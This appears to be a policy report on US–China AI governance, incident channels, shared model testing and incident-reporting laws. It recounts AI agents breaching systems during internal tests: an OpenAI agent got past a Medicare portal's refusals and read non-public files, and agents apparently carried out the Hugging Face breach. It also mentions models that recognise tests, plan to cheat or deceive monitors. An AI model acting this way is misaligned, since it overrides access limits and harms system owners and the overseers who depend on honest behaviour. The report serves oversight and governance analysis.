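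Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has been more open to cooperation than Trump's public statements suggest. He joined President Macron's meeting in Paris on 9 November, and the next day he gave a speech in New York about relations with China. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He also confirmed that they would set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Exchanging testing practices is a much smaller step than promising to test, but the Paris Call covers many of the same subjects, so the American government objects more to making shared commitments than to the subjects themselves.

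The United States also spends little on government testing. Its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI's new name, receives about $10 million a year. WSOC-TV puts that at one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, although the American government has authority over far more frontier developers.

### The Chinese position

China's foreign ministry has used language that would fit in the Call for Control. On 15 September its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the UN should play the main role, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). On 28 September he repeated his point about the UN and said China was ready to keep talking to the United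 States through their intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China would not have to change its stated policy to accept the Call's request that UN member states explore a new institution.

Much of China's policy dates from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which it published in October 2023. The initiative supports a testing system based on levels of risk, and discussions within the UN on an international institution for AI. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which is mainly a complaint about American restrictions on chips.

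China's foreign ministry made a similar complaint on 16 November 2026, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026).

China benefits from this position whether or not it believes in it. A rule against withholding technology helps a country with less computing power, and a UN process gives China many potential allies among developing countries. The position is hard to build into a framework because it combines safety with access to technology. If a UN text adopted all of it, the United States would have to give up its chip controls to get an agreement on safety. Negotiators could try to separate the two subjects, but China would then lose much of what it hopes to gain.

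China has a domestic guidance document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its national committee on cybersecurity standards published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. The current version appears to be 3.0, which is listed among the topics of a September report in Free Press Journal. Version 2.0 covers the loss of human control over AI and the danger that models could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. These are close to the severe risks that ministers described in Seoul in 2024, in a text China did not sign, so the missing signature is poor evidence that Chinese officials dismiss the risks. However, the framework is advice, and a Chinese developer that ignores it does not automatically break a law.

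### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The American side raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology.

In November that year, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and neither could check whether the other was complying. But both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, which makes it firmer than most of what followed.

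Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says that he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The results on AI were modest. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries. But in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, specialists saw only uncertain promise in the new channels for consultation.

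Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI again in September during trade talks. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges in-depth, constructive and candid, a word diplomats often use for open disagreement.

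Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, on 24 September. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement did not give a starting date for the channel, list the incidents that would justify using it or specify what information each side would share. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the leaders had left their competition over technology unresolved.

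The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry kept the usual term and calls the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

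The names matter because they are not always treated as synonyms. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could argue that the agent involved was not superintelligent. A shared definition of the systems covered would remove this excuse, whatever the governments called the dialogue.

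### What happened in November

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether officials met that day. The month's known results come from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

At his meeting with Trump, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting also included a pledge to cooperate more on AI.

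Bessent described a more specific result on American television the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But his wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that people are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

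These are very different rules. If a general orders an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the order satisfies the rule about launching an operation, but the drones break the rule about any military decision. Written wording could settle which rule applies, but VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's army wanted AI to speed up its decisions. He warned that, without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommended. A person could then be formally in charge but have little real control.

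The AI talks are also closely tied to trade. Bessent and He lead both, and 聯合新聞網 reports that officials prepared the November round within the trade consultations. AI therefore gets the attention of two senior officials who meet often, but tariff disputes could also disrupt the talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

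Contacts between the two armed forces are more routine. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that defence officials held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that a working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Even so, an agreement on preventing accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed among themselves. The same problem could affect the AI channel.

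### What an incident channel can and cannot do

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell another what has happened and what it is doing about it. Its main use is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

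For a warning to arrive in time, several things have to go right:

1. The developer or the victim notices that an agent has entered a system without permission.
2. Someone traces the agent to its developer.
3. The developer informs its own government.
4. That government decides that the incident is serious enough to report and contacts the other one.
5. The government receiving the message believes it.

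The July breach of Hugging Face shows how easily the first two steps can take too long. OpenAI's technical report and press coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so the American government could not have learned the cause from OpenAI before then. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had a week to draw its own conclusions. A channel could still have helped during that week, but only if the American side had been willing to say that it didn't know who was responsible and was investigating.

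Governments have more control over the third step. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two sides would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought the channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

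The experts VOA interviewed expected different thresholds. Triolo thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would catch more incidents before anyone knew how bad they were, but could produce many trivial alerts. Chan's would produce few alerts, but some would come after the damage. A sensible compromise would be to have technical staff exchange information about unauthorised access and to alert senior officials only when serious harm was likely.

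Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can report an accident without admitting hostile intent, but it has no reason to report an attack it ordered. It might, however, help trace criminals who used a model from its country. Sisson thought that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. The people at each end of the channel would therefore need technical knowledge and a way to reach their president at any hour.

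The message also has to be believable. A government that had launched a cyberattack could blame a runaway agent, so an assurance alone proves little. The message would be more convincing if it included facts the recipient could check, such as the network addresses the agents used, when they started and when the developer cut them off. But those details might reveal weaknesses in the developer's systems or the victim's. Triolo made a related point when he said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

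A channel also does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that technicians use every week might work better than one that officials use only in a crisis, because the technicians would have less to lose by answering.

A channel for reporting incidents could reduce the chance that two governments respond to a software failure as though it were an act of war. That is a large benefit for something that needs only a few dozen staff and would not require either country to slow its developers. But even a channel that worked perfectly would not prevent the incidents it reported, limit what developers build, shut down an agent or let one country inspect another's laboratories.

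### The dispute over copied models

The American government accuses Chinese companies of taking capabilities from American models. The usual method, called distillation, is to send a leading model a very large number of questions and train another model to imitate its answers. Companies often do this with their own models, to make a cheaper version of an expensive one. The dispute is over doing it with a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

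A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Beijing denies the charge.

Outsiders have trouble judging who is right. An American developer can spot accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions, but the people behind them can use false names or go through intermediaries. A Chinese model that sounds like an American one is weak evidence of copying, because the internet contains a lot of text written by American models, and any developer may have trained on it. It is also uncertain how much copying helps. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would roughly double without help from the leaders, but that help includes things that break no rules, such as reading published research,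 so copied outputs would account for only part of the difference.

Copying matters for safety even if its effect on the race is small. A model trained on another model's answers can learn that model's skills without learning to refuse dangerous requests, particularly if the developer leaves the refusals out of the training data. American companies have responded by making their models harder to copy, which may also make them harder for outside evaluators to study.

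The charge that Chinese companies are stealing from American models also makes joint testing harder to arrange. In the tests of Kimi K3, British and American institutes ran American models with their safeguards switched off. The American government would be unlikely to give Chinese testers the same access while it believed the charge. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed, avoids this problem because neither side has to share a model.

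Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. AISI and CAISI found in July that the leading American models were much better at hacking than Kimi K3, so the most powerful hacking tools are American. Bessent has a better case on control, because Moonshot cannot take back the published weights of Kimi K3, whereas an American company can close the account of a customer who uses its model for an attack.

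China's foreign ministry rejects the idea that the country's progress in AI endangers others. In a 14 September post reproduced by Free Press Journal, it responded to claims that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

### Chip controls as they now stand

American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy and, increasingly, which they can rent. The best chip they can buy is Nvidia's H200, and the seller needs a licence. Bessent said China had placed few orders for it while trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. Trump has suggested that the United States could allow their sale in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*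 on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not buy. HeadTopics reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is a company headquartered in the United States. The exemption makes some sense, because Washington can regulate an American company's customers directly. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which the five countries are unlikely to welcome.

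The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. China has a strong position in some minerals. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times.

UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress* describes proposals for Congress to add chip controls to the yearly defence bill in December. They include closer oversight of licences for China, tracking of licensed chips, an end to access through cloud services, and coordination with allies on chip-making equipment. If they became law, Trump would have less freedom to relax the controls in a deal with Xi.

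American officials say their aim is limited. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, The Korea Times reported. Chinese officials have little reason to find this reassuring, because a policy that keeps China's computing power permanently behind America's would look much the same to them whichever of these aims it served.

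This suspicion affects safety proposals. A Chinese official could see a limit on training compute as a way to make the American lead permanent, even if its terms were the same for both countries, because the United States already has several times as much computing power. The export controls also encourage China to develop chips that the United States cannot track or withhold, so they may provide less leverage over time.

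Washington could conceivably relax its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Chan called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump had more room to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations would allow. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. But if the American lead seemed about to vanish, cooperation might become easier, because American officials would have more to gain from a joint limit.

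Trump and Xi largely kept chips and safety separate in Shenzhen. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to HeadTopics. Xi said the two sides should manage the differences they could not yet resolve. Separating the subjects allows small agreements while the larger dispute continues, but rules out any that would affect computing power.

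### The positions compared

The table sets out each government's stated position in early December 2026.

| Item | United States | China | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Expects to exchange methods for testing before release; relies on voluntary company promises | Supports testing based on levels of risk; regulators review public AI services | Exchange of methods |
| Incident notice | Agreed to a direct channel | Agreed to a direct channel | Agreement in principle, with no definition of an incident |
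| Thresholds | Has accepted none in an international agreement | Has accepted none in an international agreement | None yet, though the incident channel needs one |
| Slowing development | Trump refuses | Wants stronger safeguards but has not offered to slow down | Neither has offered to slow down |
| New institution | Opposes a global regulator | Wants the UN in the main role, and initiated the World AI Cooperation Organisation | None beyond the two countries' own dialogue |
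| Human control | "Human judgment firmly in command" | AI "always" under human control | Broad agreement in words |

The incident channel may produce the first threshold that both governments accept. To run it, they must decide what to report, and a definition of a serious incident is less threatening to either side than a limit on a model's abilities. The definition would cover past events, so nobody would have to predict what a model might do. Other countries could later copy it, which would help the Call for Control's signatories because their text lacks one.

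Human control is the easiest principle to carry over into a wider agreement. It is the first of the four guardrails that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants in the Manchester Compact, and both Xi and Bessent have endorsed something close to it. Burnham could probably get both governments to accept a sentence on human control, but it would be much harder to get them to agree to a test of whether a developer had kept it.

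Some companies have gone further than either government in slowing development. Dario Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV reported. Six weeks is about a third of China's lag behind the United States on Epoch AI's September index. A company can delay once by that much and stay ahead of Chinese developers, but three or four such delays in a row, with no similar pause in China, would erase most or all of its lead.

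Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AISI intends to publish its proposed international standards before then. The two governments could use the meeting to agree on what counts as an incident and who will answer the calls, without endorsing the British plan.

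## Common tests and incident reports

The leaders all propose independent evaluation and incident reports, but leave others to work out the procedures. Governments can use tests to find out what a model can do before it causes harm, and incident reports to catch what the tests miss. Both depend on seemingly minor details, such as how many times testers run a task or which mailbox receives a warning.

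### How a shared test would run

Testers first have to agree on a specific danger. "Cyberattacks" is too broad to test, but "takes control of a mid-sized company's network without human help" is narrow enough for two institutes to recognise the same result. They also have to agree on the kind of evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a system can do, tests of whether it behaves badly, and reviews of a company's safety procedures. If a model can break into a network but does so only on a user's orders, its result on a test of behaviour is reassuring even though its ability is alarming.

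Next, the testers build a task that stands in for the danger. This could be a simulated network for hacking, or a harmless laboratory procedure that takes skills similar to those needed for biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has published advice on testing the whole system people use, including its tools, instead of the model alone, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Anthropic has also warned that single questions may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first, then help after the user rephrases it several times.

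The testers then need access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off, because a refusal by the public version may show only that the safeguards work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers provided their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. These notes can show that a model recognised a test or planned to cheat.

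Testers choose how many attempts a model gets, how long each attempt lasts and which tools it can use. They also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Outsiders can compare scores from a shared test only if these settings are fixed or at least published.

The testers compare the score with a threshold they set beforehand, since setting it afterwards would let everyone pick the number that suits them. They also need a rule for scores too uncertain to show whether a model is over the threshold. A cautious rule would treat such a model as over the threshold until further runs show otherwise, which would give the developer a reason to help with those runs.

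The last decision is who receives the results. METR sent each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. This arrangement protects secrets, but it also lets a developer withhold embarrassing facts. Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive details, such as data on dangerous biology or hacking and ways to defeat a model's safeguards. A framework would also need a rule for telling other governments that a model has crossed a threshold, and that rule would be much stronger if it did not require the developer's consent.

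### What ten runs can settle

AISI's simulated attack on a network illustrates the judging step. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. These results alone don't establish that the Anthropic model is twice as good at hacking.

Ten runs per model are too few to rank two models when one succeeds six times and the other three. A 95% interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the observed result. It runs from about 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10, and from about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10. These intervals overlap, which doesn't by itself prove that the models are equal, but luck alone could easily produce such a gap. If the nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs, one model would lead by three or more about 37% of the time.

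Testers would need about 42 runs of each model on a single task to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 30%. That is roughly four times the work.

The same scores can still show whether a model meets a threshold, depending on how the threshold is worded. Both models meet "can finish the attack at least once". Neither result settles "finishes more than half the time", because 50% lies inside both intervals. The looser wording may suit hacking better, since an attacker can usually try again. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, and each attempt were independent, the models would succeed at least once in five attempts 99% and 83% of the time, respectively. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, so these figures are probably too high.

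Repeating a test also doesn't remove the differences between a simulated network and a real one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR it was "very difficult" to be sure results meant much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can change the result.

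### Different thresholds for the same danger

Developers use different words for what sounds like the same threshold. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for a report that favours regulation, gives two examples from August 2025. OpenAI thought GPT-5 might give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Google placed its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at an "early alert threshold", which concerns giving a "low-resourced actor" significant help with dual-use scientific protocols, or laboratory methods with both peaceful and harmful uses.

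A trained biologist with little money is a low-resourced actor but not a novice. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done without the model, so a proper test needs a comparison group working without it. Google's phrase "early alert" suggests a threshold set some way below the level of real danger. One model could therefore cross Google's threshold and stay under OpenAI's, or the reverse, even if both companies are honest.

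Legislators have used yet another threshold. A California State Assembly analysis of the state's frontier AI bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody can measure deaths in a test, so a developer has to choose an ability to test for that it thinks could lead to them.

Shared wording would not solve this, because two developers could test the same words differently. One might set a written exam in virology, while the other might watch beginners work in a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when they tested each other's public models and published the results in August 2025. Each company used its own tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The exercise was a good way to find blind spots, but it did not measure the two companies' models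 on the same scale.

If models are tested on the same tasks, governments can define a threshold as a number. For example, they might agree that a model needs extra safeguards if beginners who use it complete a harmless stand-in procedure twice as often as beginners with only a search engine. Governments would still argue over whether "twice" was right, but they would be arguing about a specific limit, and developers could still set a stricter one.

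### The institutes and their network

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have the strongest published record of testing frontier models for governments. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's budget. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said AISI's test of Claude Mythos in April 2026 had made other governments "extremely interested" in learning from it (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

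Newer institutes have less money and authority. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that Australia's plan of December 2025 gave its institute A$30 million and an advisory role without statutory powers. An institute of that size would struggle to build a full set of tests alone. In May 2026 Australia signed an agreement with Britain to share information on AI capabilities and testing methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026).

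The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", and *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement.

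The members have held three joint testing exercises. The first attempt was in November 2024, and in the second exercise they studied how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

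The participants ran these exercises to improve their methods, not to decide whether a particular model was safe to release. The Australian account of the language exercise and the UK AI Security Institute's account of the agent exercise name every member of the network except the United States. American testers may have helped informally, but a framework could not rely on the network's exercises to involve the US government, which has authority over most frontier developers.

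In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, meant mainly for evaluators outside government. It covers choosing tests, keeping settings comparable, eliciting a model's best performance and keeping records. A common threshold would be meaningless without agreement on settings and records. The next guides are to give particular attention to agents.

China is not a member of the network. Its absence matters little for open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which the other institutes can test anyway, but it matters more for closed Chinese models and for tests before release. Chinese testers also don't help choose the common tasks, so Beijing could reasonably dispute a result that went against a Chinese company. Without admitting China, the members could reduce this problem by inviting Chinese researchers to run the published methods on the same models and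 compare scores.

Pairs of governments can do more together than the whole network. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, and their statement, republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), sets out three areas of work:

- developing compatible security standards, so that people in both countries can recognise and adopt the same practices
- sharing more information, with sensitive reports passing through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States
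- regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and test methods, and possibly staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations

The original 2024 agreement already provided for staff secondments and shared access to British computing power, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). The main addition is the secure channel, which testers can use to share findings that are too dangerous to publish. This would be harder in a network of ten members with different security rules. The two governments made a weaker commitment on joint tests, which they promised only to explore.

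### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside tester normally sees a model briefly, just before its release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can watch how staff train, test and use models. This makes it easier to notice an accident during training, such as the one at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face breach.

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. It chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as the first, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open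 letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine, a condition Faculty would not meet.

Evaluators' right to publish has been harder to agree on than their access. On 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people cited in the Reuters article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it would remove confidential information but not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

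OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with staff from four research organisations as "embedded assessors". In September Altman had promised "employee-like access". In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

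OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October makes the restrictions on conversation more worrying. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but either way, employees who know about a problem now have some reason to keep quiet. Evaluators who cannot read messages or approach staff freely depend on those employees coming forward.

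The arrangement is better than what most outside testers had before, and it may improve as both sides gain experience. But both companies control who gets access and can end the arrangement at any time. A framework could fix this by setting a minimum level of access and having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators.

### The Medicare breach

The reporting of an incident involving the Australian government went wrong in September 2026. An OpenAI agent had been researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it tried a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way in and read non-public files.

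Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament allow a fairly exact timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the incident after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
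| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a mailbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Government security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The email came 83 days after the breach, measured in a single time zone. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days because those dates mix American and Australian time. KBIA's early report, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), dated the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents support a June date.

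The damage was minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and the government described the portal's data as not particularly sensitive. Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Checking before raising an alarm is reasonable, but a company can send a short warning and correct it later.

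The government was slow as well. Its own systems had not detected the intrusion, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after OpenAI's email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Altman about a week before that email. By then, OpenAI's security staff had known of the breach for around three weeks. A named contact in each government, on duty at all hours, would be a cheap improvement.

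### Who reports, to whom and how soon

Australian law let OpenAI decide whether to report the breach. The European Union, California and New York have each written rules for frontier developers. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. The details for California come from the statute as published by Counsel Stack. Those for New York come from a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

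| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | learns that its model was involved | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
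| Recipient | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| In force | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Last day to report, if the clock had started on 12 August | 17 August | 27 August | 15 August |

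All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so none could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. New York's rule would have cut the remaining 29 days by up to 26, and California's by up to 14. A developer can also delay New York's deadline by taking longer to determine what happened. Catching incidents sooner would require a different duty, such as checking the records of agents' test runs every week.

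The definitions of an incident probably matter more than the reporting deadlines. Most of the incidents covered by the two American laws involve death, injury or a catastrophe. New York's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got past the portal's defences, but it would probably have fallen outside both laws because it hurt nobody and no public account describes it as deceiving OpenAI. The American and Chinese governments have to agree on which incidents count before their incident channel can work.

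Even if the breach had qualified for reporting, neither American law would have ensured that Australia heard about it. California's law lets its authorities pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not list foreign governments or require anyone to tell the victim. An international framework could add the most here, by requiring a developer to notify the affected country at the same time as its own authorities, or by requiring the home government to forward the report within a day.

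A first report can be short. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model. The last item matters because both the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches came from internal tests. Victims need more detail, such as which weakness the agent exploited and when it was active, but that information should stay secret until they have fixed the weakness.

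California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its emergency office is to publish an anonymised summary every year, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report embarrassing events, but other developers might wait up to a year to learn of a common fault, and the summary might not include enough detail for them to recognise it. Aviation authorities deal with a similar problem by publishing safety lessons separately from the details that would show who was to blame. AI regulators could do the same within weeks of an incident.

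Albanese's government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that it plans to introduce a law in 2027 requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, with a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. A duty to report misaligned behaviour is broader than a duty to report physical harm, so it would cover a case like Medicare. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report data breaches by their agents. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government has not settled the reporting deadline, but that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. That protection is sensible for the breach itself,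 as long as it doesn't also excuse poor safeguards.

### Secrecy, cost, gaming and unequal access

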